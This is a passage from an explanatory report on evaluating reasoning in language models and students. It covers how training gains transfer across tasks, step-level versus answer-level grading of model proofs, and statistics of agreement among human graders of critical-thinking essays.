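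Much of this training is reinforcement learning, the score-based method described earlier. Developers often use mathematics for it because the answers are easy to check. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) introduced an index that is positive when a model's improvement in mathematics carries over to other areas and negative when its performance in those areas declines. The gains carried over in some of the mathematics-trained models but not in others.

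*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models of several sizes on mathematics. The models generally improved on mathematics tests they hadn't trained on, but their performance on programming and science questions stayed flat, and the largest models got worse at a type of logic puzzle. The first two results look like near transfer without far transfer. The decline on logic puzzles is more surprising, because we don't expect an algebra course to make students worse at them.

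In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, so the training material alone did not determine what transferred. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it got better at programming but not at everything else.

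To find out why, Cheng and colleagues collected Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. They used a language model to sort the answers by strategy, such as trying every possibility or working the result out algebraically. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's answers used three strategies, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used the same one. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, but the original model might have produced it in a larger sample.

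They then built a simplified mathematical model of the process. Training on mathematics favours the strategies that work on mathematics problems, and the preference spreads to other questions that the model represents in a similar way. Among the favoured strategies, the model keeps its old preferences. If it carries out every suitable strategy correctly, its chance of success after training is:

*chance of success = original probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable ÷ original probability of all favoured strategies*

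Suppose a model tries to solve a logic puzzle with algebra 50% of the time, by elimination 30% of the time and with a table 20% of the time. Only elimination and the table work, so it succeeds half the time. If training leads the model to use only algebra and elimination, in the same ratio as before, its success rate falls to 30/80, or 37.5%. If it learns to use only elimination and the table, the rate rises to 100%, and if it learns to use only algebra, the rate falls to zero.

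As in Willingham's account of people, success depends on choosing the right method as well as being able to carry it out. But people in the tumour experiment failed to think of a method they knew, whereas training can make a model less likely to use a method that was already working for it. The theory rests on strong simplifying assumptions, and Cheng and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with it. Their two models are also small compared with the leading ones, which are trained on a much wider mix of tasks.

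### Teaching models to reconstruct arguments

Students in critical thinking courses are often asked to rewrite an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, including any unstated premises. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this exercise helps language models. They used a larger model to reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers and other sources, with software to check its logic, and then trained small models on most of the reconstructions.

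The experiment had two versions. In the first, models learned reconstruction and then trained on each of seven critical thinking tasks. Comparison models trained only on the tasks, for the same total number of steps. In the second, models that already followed instructions learned reconstruction and were then tested without further training. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen3-4B, also trained on task | Qwen3-8B, also trained on task | Qwen3-4B, no task training | Qwen2.5-7B, no task training |
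|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (WebisArgQuality20) | +1.6 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +11.5 |
| Argument quality (UKPConvArg2) | +0.4 | +0.4 | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Argument quality (WebisCMV20) | +2.2 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Whether a conclusion adds anything new | +0.5 | +0.3 | +4.3 | −2.2 |
| Finding the unstated premise | +4.2 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +4.3 |
| Legal arguments | +11.3 | +8.2 | −3.7 | +1.5 |
| Logical reasoning | +4.9 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +3.7 |

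All 14 changes in the first version were gains, though many were small. The models in that version had also been trained on each task, so the result shows that reconstruction is good preparation for learning the tasks. The second version is a better test of transfer, and it produced 11 gains and three losses. The legal task had the largest gains in the first version and the largest loss in the second.

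Reconstruction doesn't explain every gain. When the smaller model in the first version trained on only the text of the arguments, its logical reasoning improved by 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 with the reconstructions. On the legal task, the text alone added only 1.4 points, so the reconstructions seem to have mattered there.

Ryu and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in general critical thinking ability. I'd call it near transfer, because all seven tasks involve judging or completing arguments. In follow-up tests, practice on fallacious arguments made the models worse at the tasks, apparently because the tasks contain few fallacies, so the researchers left those arguments out of the training. Such practice shouldn't weaken a general skill of analysing arguments, so this finding also suggests near transfer.

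### How models can rank alike across tasks and still be uneven

Before any of this extra training, the newer Qwen3-4B beat Qwen2.5-7B on six of the seven tasks and trailed by less than half a point on the other. When the better models in a large group are better at almost everything, statisticians can summarise most of the differences between models with a single number, called a common factor. An evaluator could then place models on one capability scale, even if they had taken different tests.

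A model that scores high on the scale may not reason well about every subject. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on contract law, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on planning train timetables. The correlation between the two tests is a perfect 1, yet every model scores 40 points lower on timetables. A correlation measures whether the models that do better on one test also do better on the other, but it doesn't measure the gap between their scores on the two tests.

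A strong common factor can also hide individual quirks. Imagine that each score is the sum of three parts: the model's overall capability, the easiness of the test and a quirk peculiar to that model on that test. If the quirks are unrelated and equally large on both tests, the correlation between the tests across models is:

*correlation = variance of capability ÷ (variance of capability + variance of quirks)*

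Suppose a comparison includes both weak and strong models, and their capability has a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. If quirks specific to each subject have a standard deviation of 8 points, or a variance of 64, the correlation between subjects is 400/464, or .86. Among leading models, whose capability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same quirks reduce the correlation to 25/89, or .28. So a factor that explains most of the differences between old and new models may be little help in choosing between this year's best ones.

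We know much more about how abilities go together in people than in language models. If a job applicant can prove difficult theorems, an employer can usually assume that they can also read a timetable, because people who can prove theorems have almost always learned to read timetables along the way. A model need not learn skills in that order. Its strengths depend on the text it was trained on, the tasks its developers rewarded and the strategies it already tended to use before those rewards.

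The transfer studies show that human patterns of ability across subjects can be badly misleading when applied to models. A neurologist is worse at heart cases than at brain cases but still better than a novice, so a person's expertise in one area is at least a good sign of ability in the next. But extra mathematics training made some models worse at logic puzzles. Qwen and Gemma also responded differently to identical problems, so it is risky to predict one model's pattern of abilities even from another model's.

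Someone who wants to use a model for legal analysis should therefore test it on enough different legal tasks that the peculiarities of any one task have little effect on the overall score. A high score in mathematics is a reason to run these tests, but it is a poor substitute for their results.

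## Should a grader score the answer, the steps or the whole argument?

Educators faced an early version of this choice when deciding between multiple-choice questions, which score only the answer, and essays or performance tasks, which show a grader some of the reasoning. Multiple choice is far cheaper to score. Liu and colleagues cite a 1993 comparison by the testing researchers Howard Wainer and David Thissen, in which scoring ten open questions cost about $30 and scoring enough multiple-choice questions to reach the same reliability cost one cent. But multiple-choice questions usually cost more to write, so the saving depends on how often the test maker can reuse them.

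The CLA+ shows how much noisier an open task can be. Its hour-long written task had the reliability of .43 mentioned earlier, but the whole test, which adds half an hour of multiple choice, reached .87, and most of that came from the shorter section. A later document from the test's maker, CAE's *Test Reliability (Consistency)*, gives .79 to .80 for the multiple-choice section alone. (The .92 quoted earlier for the written task reflects only how well three scores for one memo agree.)

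Multiple choice may also lose less information than its critics suppose. A 2003 meta-analysis of 63 studies, which Liu and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of .95 between scores on multiple-choice and open questions when the questions had the same wording, and .92 when they didn't. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) found that the open questions on two American school exams, in chemistry and history, added little information to the multiple-choice sections. For critical thinking, colleges' average scores on the two formats correlated at .93.

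That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because averaging over a college's students removes most of the noise in individual scores. Among individual students, the multiple-choice Watson–Glaser and the Ennis–Weir essay correlated at only .37, although those tests also differ in content. Liu and colleagues still want tests to include open tasks, since recognising a good option is a different ability from thinking of one, and problems outside tests seldom come with a list of options.

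### Three ways to score the clinic trace

The clinic trace gets full marks if only its answer is scored. If each step is scored, steps 1 and 2, which only copy numbers from the question, pass, and step 3 fails because it compares raw counts instead of rates. Step 4 is harder to score because it follows logically from step 3, which is wrong. Some examiners give credit for such a step under a rule called "error carried forward", while others fail everything built on an error.

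The table gives the trace's score under several rules. The last column gives the score it would have received if the model had started with two extra steps copying out how many patients each clinic treated.

| Scoring rule | Trace as written | With two more copied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Right | Right |
| Share of steps that follow | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Same, failing any step that rests on an error | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
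| Does every step follow? | No | No |
| Location of the first error | Step 3 | Step 5 |

Steps that only repeat a number raise the share of sound steps without improving the reasoning. An average over steps gives each of them as much weight as the step of deciding what to compare, which is the only hard part of this question.

Holistic scoring, which gives one judgement on the whole argument, avoids that problem because a grader can decide that comparing raw counts is enough to fail the trace. A holistic grader can also consider what the argument leaves out. Suppose a model calculates both rates correctly and recommends Clinic B to a patient without checking whether the clinic took healthier patients. A strict step grader would fail the recommendation because it doesn't follow from the rates, but almost all practical advice would fail by that standard. A holistic grader can treat the omission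 as serious or minor, though two holistic graders can disagree about which it is.

Marking schemes for mathematics competitions are a compromise. They award points for particular parts of a proof, often up to a total of seven, and can give more points to the crucial parts. A scheme for the clinic question might give most of its points for comparing rates, so the copied facts would add little to the score.

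### Is the final answer enough?

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a right answer is not enough to show that a model reasoned. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, where both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. A model can also get a right answer by remembering it, or by associating words in the question with words in the answer. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next from habit, though their accuracy would be the same.

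The guide therefore ranks claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. Accuracy alone is level 0. Publishing the traces without testing them is level 1, and checking the steps is level 2. For level 2, Nwadike and colleagues propose two measures:

- *step validity rate = the share of steps that pass, averaged over all traces*
- *verified solution rate = the share of traces in which every step passes*

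This report calls their "validity" step soundness. The clinic trace has a step rate of .75 and a verified solution rate of 0. They want a program to check the steps where possible, with a rubric-based grader as a fallback that provides weaker evidence. They also recommend testing faithfulness separately, since a sound trace may not have influenced the answer.

People who prefer to score answers have some good arguments. An evaluator who also asks the version with 100 patients at Clinic B can catch the clinic error without reading the trace. Nwadike and colleagues want test makers to generate fresh versions of their questions, which also makes memorised answers less useful. Answer scoring still works when a developer hides the trace or the trace is unfaithful, and many users just want the right answer. Halpern's outcome-based definition of critical thinking would support answer scoring fairly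 well, while Ennis's fits better with grading the steps.

I think the argument for grading steps is strongest when someone needs to know why a model failed, or when the steps are the product, as in a proof. It is a weaker reason to distrust accuracy over many fresh questions, though models with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in how well they reason. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts check the proofs behind models' right answers to recent competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar answer accuracy, but also requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

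### How step grading works

Large-scale step grading took off in 2023 with PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels marking individual steps in model-written mathematics as correct or incorrect. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K's creators used step labels to train a model that solved 78% of test problems, substantially more than one trained on final answers. A model that learns to score steps is called a process reward model.

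Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for automatic ones. One method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that training on such labels produces scores that measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the clinic trace, step 3 leads straight to the right answer, so it would get an excellent label. Pandit and colleagues think this is why rewarding steps in training has brought only limited gains over rewarding answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a grader trained on automatic labels was very poor at locating errors. The best grader in that comparison had extra large-scale, step-level training.

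To test a step grader, researchers need solutions in which people have already found the errors. For Hard2Verify, three leading models of 2025 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, marked 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions and failed any step that rested on an earlier mistake. The work took over 500 hours, or more than 16 minutes a step. Overall, 58% of the steps passed. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were right throughout. Reporting only the share of correct steps would make that model look much better at proofs than it was.

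Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders on these solutions. Their main measure averages a grader's accuracy on sound and unsound work, so a grader that passes everything scores 50% on steps. The best grader, GPT-5, scored 87% on individual steps and 90% on whether a whole solution was sound, but only 71% when it had to locate the first error. The weak graders passed nearly everything. The published averages imply that Llama 3.3 70B approved about 98% of the sound steps and caught about 10% of the unsound ones.

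This weakness had not shown up on easier tests. A process reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team scored 78 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an earlier test made up mostly of problems with a single final answer, but 37 on Hard2Verify.

All these graders are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to the best ones now. But finding the first error was still harder than labelling individual steps in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests graders on the work of models that use tools such as search engines. The best grader there, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error in 65.8% of cases. This is probably because an early mistake causes later ones, and it is easier to see that the later steps are wrong than to find the first mistake.

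Some tests ask only for the first error. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic, does this because it is hard to decide whether a step is flawed when it relies on an earlier false conclusion. *LSR-Ben* also reports that steps vary so much in size that it is difficult to give annotators consistent instructions. The copied facts in the clinic trace caused the same problem.

Locating errors matters because a grader can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. Someone who rejects the clinic trace because they think 64 is a misprint is right by luck, and will probably miss the same mistake elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws to detect this. It contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language, and experts marked the errors in the flawed ones. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory (the mathematics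 of networks), includes an example of the problem. On one topic, human experts attributed most of the errors to invented facts, while a model grader attributed errors in the same answers to a wrong choice of method.

### Do experts agree about whole proofs?

Mathematical proofs should suit human graders because the standards are unusually clear. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those.

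If each judge makes a mistake with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*.904 = (1 − p)² + p²*

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. But two judges who overlook the same subtle error count as agreeing, so the true error rate could be higher.

Other researchers asked experts for finer distinctions. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to six American olympiad problems and had two experts grade the 48 results. Two experts graded 65 undergraduate answers for *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026). *IMProofBench* (2025) used research-level problems, and several experts graded the models' answers to 18 of them.

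The table compares their agreement and GTBench's. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. The kappa for Dekoninck and colleagues is an estimate that assumes each judge passed 43% of the proofs, the share that were correct in the whole collection.

| Source | Scale | Agreement between experts |
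|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% identical, kappa about .80 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 0 to 7 | 58% identical, 85% within a point, weighted kappa .76 |
| *IMProofBench* | 0 to 3 | 56% identical, 90% within a point, kappa .40 |
| *GTBench* | Partial credit | Kappa from .48 to .77 |
| *Automated Feedback Generation* | Course grades | 32% identical |

The IMProofBench graders also answered separate yes-or-no questions about each solution, so we can compare fairly directly how often they agreed on the three things one could score. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, 66.7% on whether the logic was incorrect, and 68.9% on whether the solution showed mathematical insight. These figures are rough because they cover only 18 problems, but the graders agreed much more often on the end result than on the logic or the insight.

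Some of this disagreement can be resolved. In several cases, one grader rejected a proof because they didn't know of a theorem it cited. Disagreement over how severely to penalize an error is harder to resolve. *GTBench* attributes much of its experts' disagreement to this, and it also arises between people and models. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a graduate and an undergraduate assistant agreed on 87% of their scores for solution quality, while the graduate assistant and a model agreed on 67%. The model often found a real mistake but judged it more harshly than the assistants did.

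Model graders have nearly closed the price gap that Wainer and Thissen described. Dekoninck and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3-235B, grade 292 proofs for $3.79, or about 1.3 cents each. It matched the human verdict 81.8% of the time, while rejecting every proof would have matched it 64% of the time. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap graders match the leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost.

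But Wainer and Thissen compared costs at equal reliability, and on finer scales, none of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the expert grades as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Averages again look more reliable than individual scores. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with human averages at .96 on basic problems and .93 on advanced ones. Its developers still recommend human checks when the grade of an individual proof matters.

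### What a formal proof checker settles

When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called a kernel checks whether the steps follow, so nobody has to judge them. But in 2025, models solved far fewer problems with formal proofs than with proofs in ordinary language. Dekoninck and colleagues reported that the best specialised model for formal proofs solved fewer than 19% of problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved 83% of a sample. A newer formal system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50%.

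The weak point is the translation into formal language. A correct translation of "Clinic B had the higher recovery rate" is 45/60 < 64/80. Someone who mistook "higher rate" for "more recoveries" would write 45 < 64, and the kernel would certify the clinic trace's bad argument. This mistake is easy to spot in a one-line statement. But when a theorem depends on dozens of definitions, a mistake in any of them can make the formal version easier than the real problem, or trivial. Still, checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

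A formal check also doesn't show whether a proof explains anything. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. A program could prove this for every *n* up to 1,000 by calculating a thousand sums, and the kernel would accept it. A better proof starts with a single dot and adds L-shaped borders of 3, 5 and 7 dots, each making the square one size larger. A reader of that proof learns why the rule holds for every *n*. Graders still have to judge which proof is more illuminating, and insight is one of the things the IMProofBench experts agreed on least.

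Simpler mechanical checks need even more care. A program that checked only the arithmetic in the clinic trace would find no error, because 64 is more than 45.

### Where disagreement between graders matters most

Graders of student essays never had checks like these. They could look up a date, but no program could test whether the letter about the swimming pool gives good reasons for closing it. AI evaluators can often ask for the answer in a form that a program can test, such as a number, working code or a formal proof. They can also give a model a hundred versions of the same question, which is far more than they could expect a student to answer.

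Experts give the same proof different marks, but this matters less in much of mathematics and programming, because evaluators can establish whether the work is correct without them. Disagreement matters most in work such as legal advice or policy memos, where graders' opinions may be the only evidence and nobody may know the right answer. Experts' limited time is better spent on grading that work than on checking algebra.

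People have to read a model's memos to find out whether it can write a sound one about bus routes and street lights. The model's score on problems that a program can mark may be very reliable, but it doesn't measure that ability. It is still tempting to build tests mainly from such problems, and test makers had the same incentive to use multiple choice.

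## How closely do trained human graders agree?

People who grade critical thinking essays usually get a rubric, some practice and a chance to discuss their disagreements before they start. Published levels of agreement range from faculty picking the same level about a third of the time to graders' scores correlating at .92. Part of that gap comes from the choice of statistic, because the same scores can show high agreement on one measure and low agreement on another.

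### What the statistics measure

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same score. Suppose Ann and Ben each mark the same 100 reasoning traces as sound or flawed:

| | Ben: sound | Ben: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: sound | 80 | 10 |
| Ann: flawed | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But Ann calls 90 traces sound and Ben calls 85 sound, so they would often agree even if they handed out those verdicts at random. Both would say "sound" for .90 × .85 = 76.5% of the traces and "flawed" for .10 × .15 = 1.5%, which makes 78% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 22 points they achieve:

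*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (.85 − .78) ÷ (1 − .78) = .32*

The low figure reflects a real problem. Of the 20 traces that at least one grader called flawed, the graders agreed on only five. Anyone who hired them to find bad reasoning would learn little from the 85% agreement rate.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If Ann and Ben had agreed that 45 traces were sound and 40 were flawed, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still agree 85% of the time, but kappa would be .70. Kappa also doesn't show which grader is stricter.

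Statisticians also define chance agreement in different ways. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessing graders would use every score equally often, is .70 for the original table. Gwet's AC, which assumes much less chance agreement when one verdict is far more common than the other, is .81. So the same verdicts can yield .32, .70 or .81, depending on the formula.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It usually weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the scores, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. This makes sense if large disagreements do the most harm, but a one-point gap barely lowers kappa, even when the pass mark lies between the two scores.

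The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work rather than from grader inconsistency. It therefore depends on how varied the work is. If the graders' errors have a variance of 1 and the essays' true quality has a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation is 4/5, or .80. If the essays are more alike and their quality has a variance of 1, it drops to .50, even though the variance of the graders' errors hasn't changed. Some versions of the statistic ignore a constant gap between two graders, while others treat it as disagreement.

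Szafran (2017), in *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, gives an extreme example from a university he calls Grand Plains. Pairs of faculty members scored 113 student assignments from 0 to 4. On how well the writing suited its audience and purpose, they came within a point of each other 84% of the time, yet the intraclass correlation was .09. Most of the assignments probably got similar scores, so small disagreements between graders outweighed any real differences between the assignments.

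### Results for critical thinking

The Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) publishes the VALUE rubrics, which faculty use to score ordinary coursework. The critical thinking rubric has five dimensions, such as the use of evidence, each scored from 0 to 4. In an early test, 44 faculty members from different fields each scored a few pieces of student work. They gave exactly the same score 36% of the time, while choosing scores at random would have produced 20% agreement. Liu and colleagues cite the 36% and call such agreement fairly low, though they wrongly say the scale had four categories.

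AAC&U also recalculated agreement after merging neighbouring levels. It rose to 64% with four categories and 89% with three. But with three categories, a 2, a 3 and a 4 could all count as the same score, so the 89% is a very lenient measure. On the other hand, agreement was harder to reach because the graders came from different campuses and did not discuss the rubric as a group.

AAC&U's *On Solid Ground* (2017) describes a much larger effort, in which graders attended two days of training. About 20% of the critical thinking work had two graders, and their agreement ranged from .64 to .70 across the dimensions. That looks far better than the early test, but AAC&U calculated it with Gwet's AC, which can come out much higher than Cohen's kappa, as it did for Ann and Ben. The published figures therefore don't show how much the training helped. The rubric is meant for evaluating learning at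 the level of an institution, "not for grading" (AAC&U's *Critical Thinking VALUE Rubric*), and disagreements that would be unfair to a single student can have little effect on an institution's average.

The highest agreement comes from the Critical-Thinking Assessment Test (CAT), which has 15 short-answer questions. Two people grade each answer, and a third settles any disagreement. *CAT Scan* (Possin, 2020) reports a correlation of .92 between the first two graders. Checkers who rescored a sample of the tests found that graders had departed from the answer key by an average of 5.4%, or about two of the 38 points. Students gain an average of only 3.9 points over four years of college, so a two-point error matters for an individual, although random errors would mostly cancel out in a group average.

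Possin's main complaint is about the answer key. In a made-up question he offers as similar to those on the test, more and more diners report online that they fell ill after eating at local restaurants. Students have to suggest explanations other than dirtier restaurants. A good answer is that more people now use the review site. But the key also gives credit for explanations that nobody has any evidence for, such as that people may be growing more prone to stomach trouble. When Possin objected at a training workshop, the organisers told him they wanted to reward creativity. Two graders who follow such a key faithfully will agree with each other and overrate the same weak answers.

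The original manual for the Ennis–Weir essay test reports correlations between two graders of .86 and .82 on two small sets of essays. Neither of the CLA+ reliability figures given earlier is known to measure agreement between two graders.

In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2026), Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues had graduate students grade argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. The rubric had five levels for each of six subskills, including using counterarguments and avoiding fallacies. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two graders. Many researchers require at least .8, but the team required only .6 because critical thinking is so complex.

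After two rounds of practice, the four graders reached alphas from .57, for distinguishing facts from opinions, to 1.00, for combining several sources. Three graders joined later, and their average weighted kappas with the original group ranged from .69 to .87. These are good results for such difficult material, but the first group's figures come from only ten essays. When a team practises until its graders agree on a small batch, that agreement may be partly luck. The researchers then revised the rubric again, and each person graded a separate set of essays alone, so nobody could check whether the agreement lasted.

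### Severity, halo, central tendency and drift

A high correlation between graders doesn't mean that they pass the same people. Suppose Ann, Ben and a third grader, Cho, score five essays out of 10, and the pass mark is 5:

| Essay | Ann | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Number of passes | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Each pair of graders has a correlation of exactly 1. But Ben always gives scores two points lower than Ann's, a steady difference called severity, so he fails the third essay and she passes it. Cho has the same average as Ann but keeps her scores closer to the middle, which is called central tendency, and she passes an essay that both the others fail. The correlations for the CAT and the Ennis–Weir can't rule out either problem. Both are easy to correct once someone notices the pattern, for instance by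 adding two points to all of Ben's scores. Comparative judgement avoids them by having graders choose the better of two essays.

Central tendency can be hard to tell from a real lack of variety in the essays. Peczuh and colleagues' graders gave 363 of the 500 essays the middle level for evaluating evidence, and only two got the top level. The graders may have avoided the extremes, or perhaps very few essays deserved the top level, because the designers of the original scale had high school students in mind and some of the writers were only in sixth grade.

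A grader's overall impression can spread into separate scores, making them rise and fall together too closely. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were more alike than he thought plausible. An essay grader who admires the prose may likewise give high marks for the evidence. This could be one reason the three CLA+ scores for a memo agree so well, though another may be that good writers tend to be good at analysis.

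Peczuh and colleagues tried to reduce such overlap by rewording the criteria so that one mistake wouldn't lower several scores. Another precaution is to keep teachers from grading their own students, whom they already have opinions about. *Implementing a Small-Team Rubric-Based Model for Reliable Assessment of Critical Thinking* notes that best-practice models use faculty from outside the course.

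Drift is a change in one grader's standards over time. *Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), from the business school accreditor AACSB, warns that the same reviewer may score differently from one day to the next. Random changes add noise, but a steady trend is worse. If a college grades first-year essays in autumn and final-year essays in spring, and the graders get stricter in between, students will seem to have learned less than they did.

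### What improves agreement?

The easiest way to improve agreement is to make the rubric clearer and narrower. The VALUE critical thinking rubric, as set out in UT Tyler's *VALUE Rubric Scoring Guidelines* (2020), gives a 3 for interpreting sources enough to develop a "coherent" analysis and a 4 for a "comprehensive" one. Two careful readers could easily disagree about which word fits. Peczuh and colleagues used more concrete wording, such as whether an essay contains more opinions than facts. Their graders still often couldn't tell whether a statement was a fact, because they hadn't seen the material the pupils were given.

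Researchers can find out where a rubric is unclear by asking graders to think aloud as they use it. Borowiec and Castle did this with five graders before revising a rubric for scientific argumentation.

Anchor papers are sample answers whose scores experts have already agreed on. They show graders what a 3 looks like, which a description may fail to do. In AAC&U's early test, graders had to compare their practice scores with expert scores before continuing. Most training includes something similar, so the studies here can't separate the effect of anchor papers from the effect of practice and discussion.

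The evidence on training is mixed. In *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics*, Stafford, Cousins and colleagues (2023) cite several earlier studies in which agreement improved after group training. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 12 faculty members to train either in a group or one at a time with a researcher. All 12 then scored the same ten student portfolios using the VALUE rubric for integrative learning, which means connecting ideas from different courses and experiences.

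Graders trained in a group gave identical scores 24% of the time, compared with 30% for those trained individually. On a five-level scale, 24% is barely better than guessing. The experiment had too few people to show that group discussion does harm, and because everyone had some training, it can't show whether training is better than none. Stafford and colleagues report that group training raised graders' confidence, which is a little worrying because it didn't raise their agreement.

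A second panel of six faculty members at Szafran's university agreed more closely than the first. They used the same writing rubric after similar training, but graded different assignments. Their average intraclass correlation was .75, compared with .31 for the first panel. More varied assignments could have produced part of that difference. But the second panel's members did score more alike, differing by more than a point on 4% to 6% of assignments, compared with 11% to 16% for the first panel. Szafran's best guess is that some of them argued forcefully for their practice scores, which started a useful discussion. He recommends continuing training until graders agree well enough on practice papers, however long that takes.

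Monitoring can catch problems that appear after training. Supervisors can slip already scored papers into a grader's pile or rescore a sample, as the CAT's checkers did. The checkers found an average error rate of 5.4%, slightly above the 5% limit accepted for a scoring session, so even trained graders with a detailed key needed monitoring.

Having two graders score everything reveals more disagreements, and averaging their scores reduces the effect of each grader's quirks, but it doubles the amount of grading. According to the CAT's training manual, a novice can be expected to score only six or seven tests in a day. Scoring a fifth of the student work twice, as AAC&U did for critical thinking, is enough to estimate agreement, but the scores for the rest still depend on how strict one grader is.

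When two graders disagree, a third can adjudicate. This can make an individual's score fairer, but it can also make the graders look more reliable than they are. At Grand Plains, if the first two scores differed by more than a point, the university usually averaged the two closest of the three scores and threw away the other. It then calculated reliability from the remaining scores and reported an average of .67 for the first panel, compared with the .31 mentioned above for the original scores.

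Szafran repeated the procedure with random numbers in place of scores and got an average of .64. Discarding the outliers makes almost any set of scores look consistent, so researchers should report how well the original graders agreed. A common rule of thumb is that agreement should be at least .70. Szafran notes that some researchers accept .50 or even .40, while decisions with serious consequences for individuals call for more. The CAT's .92 isn't inflated in this way because it compares the first two graders.

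### Agreement on too little

Graders can also reach agreement by ignoring the things they would disagree about. UT Tyler's guidelines, which come from AAC&U's training for certified scorers, tell graders to resist judging whether a student's content is accurate, and to look for evidence in the literal text without "reading into" it. These rules allow a historian to score a biology paper, and they probably improve agreement, because a biologist would otherwise mark down errors that the historian missed. But a paper that draws a tidy conclusion from false claims could earn a high score for critical thinking.

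The perfect agreement in Peczuh and colleagues' study, on the subskill of combining several sources, may have a similar explanation. Of the 500 essays, 91% eventually fell into the lowest two levels because they cited one source or none, so for those essays graders only had to count sources. The scores were consistent, but they were almost no use for judging how well the pupils could combine sources. If a few forceful colleagues won over the rest of Szafran's second panel, the others may have either learned something or just stopped arguing.

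Training is meant to narrow what graders consider to some extent. If a grader learns to stop marking essays down for their political opinions, agreement rises for a good reason. Narrowing is a problem when graders learn to ignore part of what the test is meant to measure. To check for this, test makers could give some high-scoring work to specialists who haven't seen the rubric and ask them to look for serious flaws. If the specialists find many, the graders are all overlooking something important.

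### Grading what language models write

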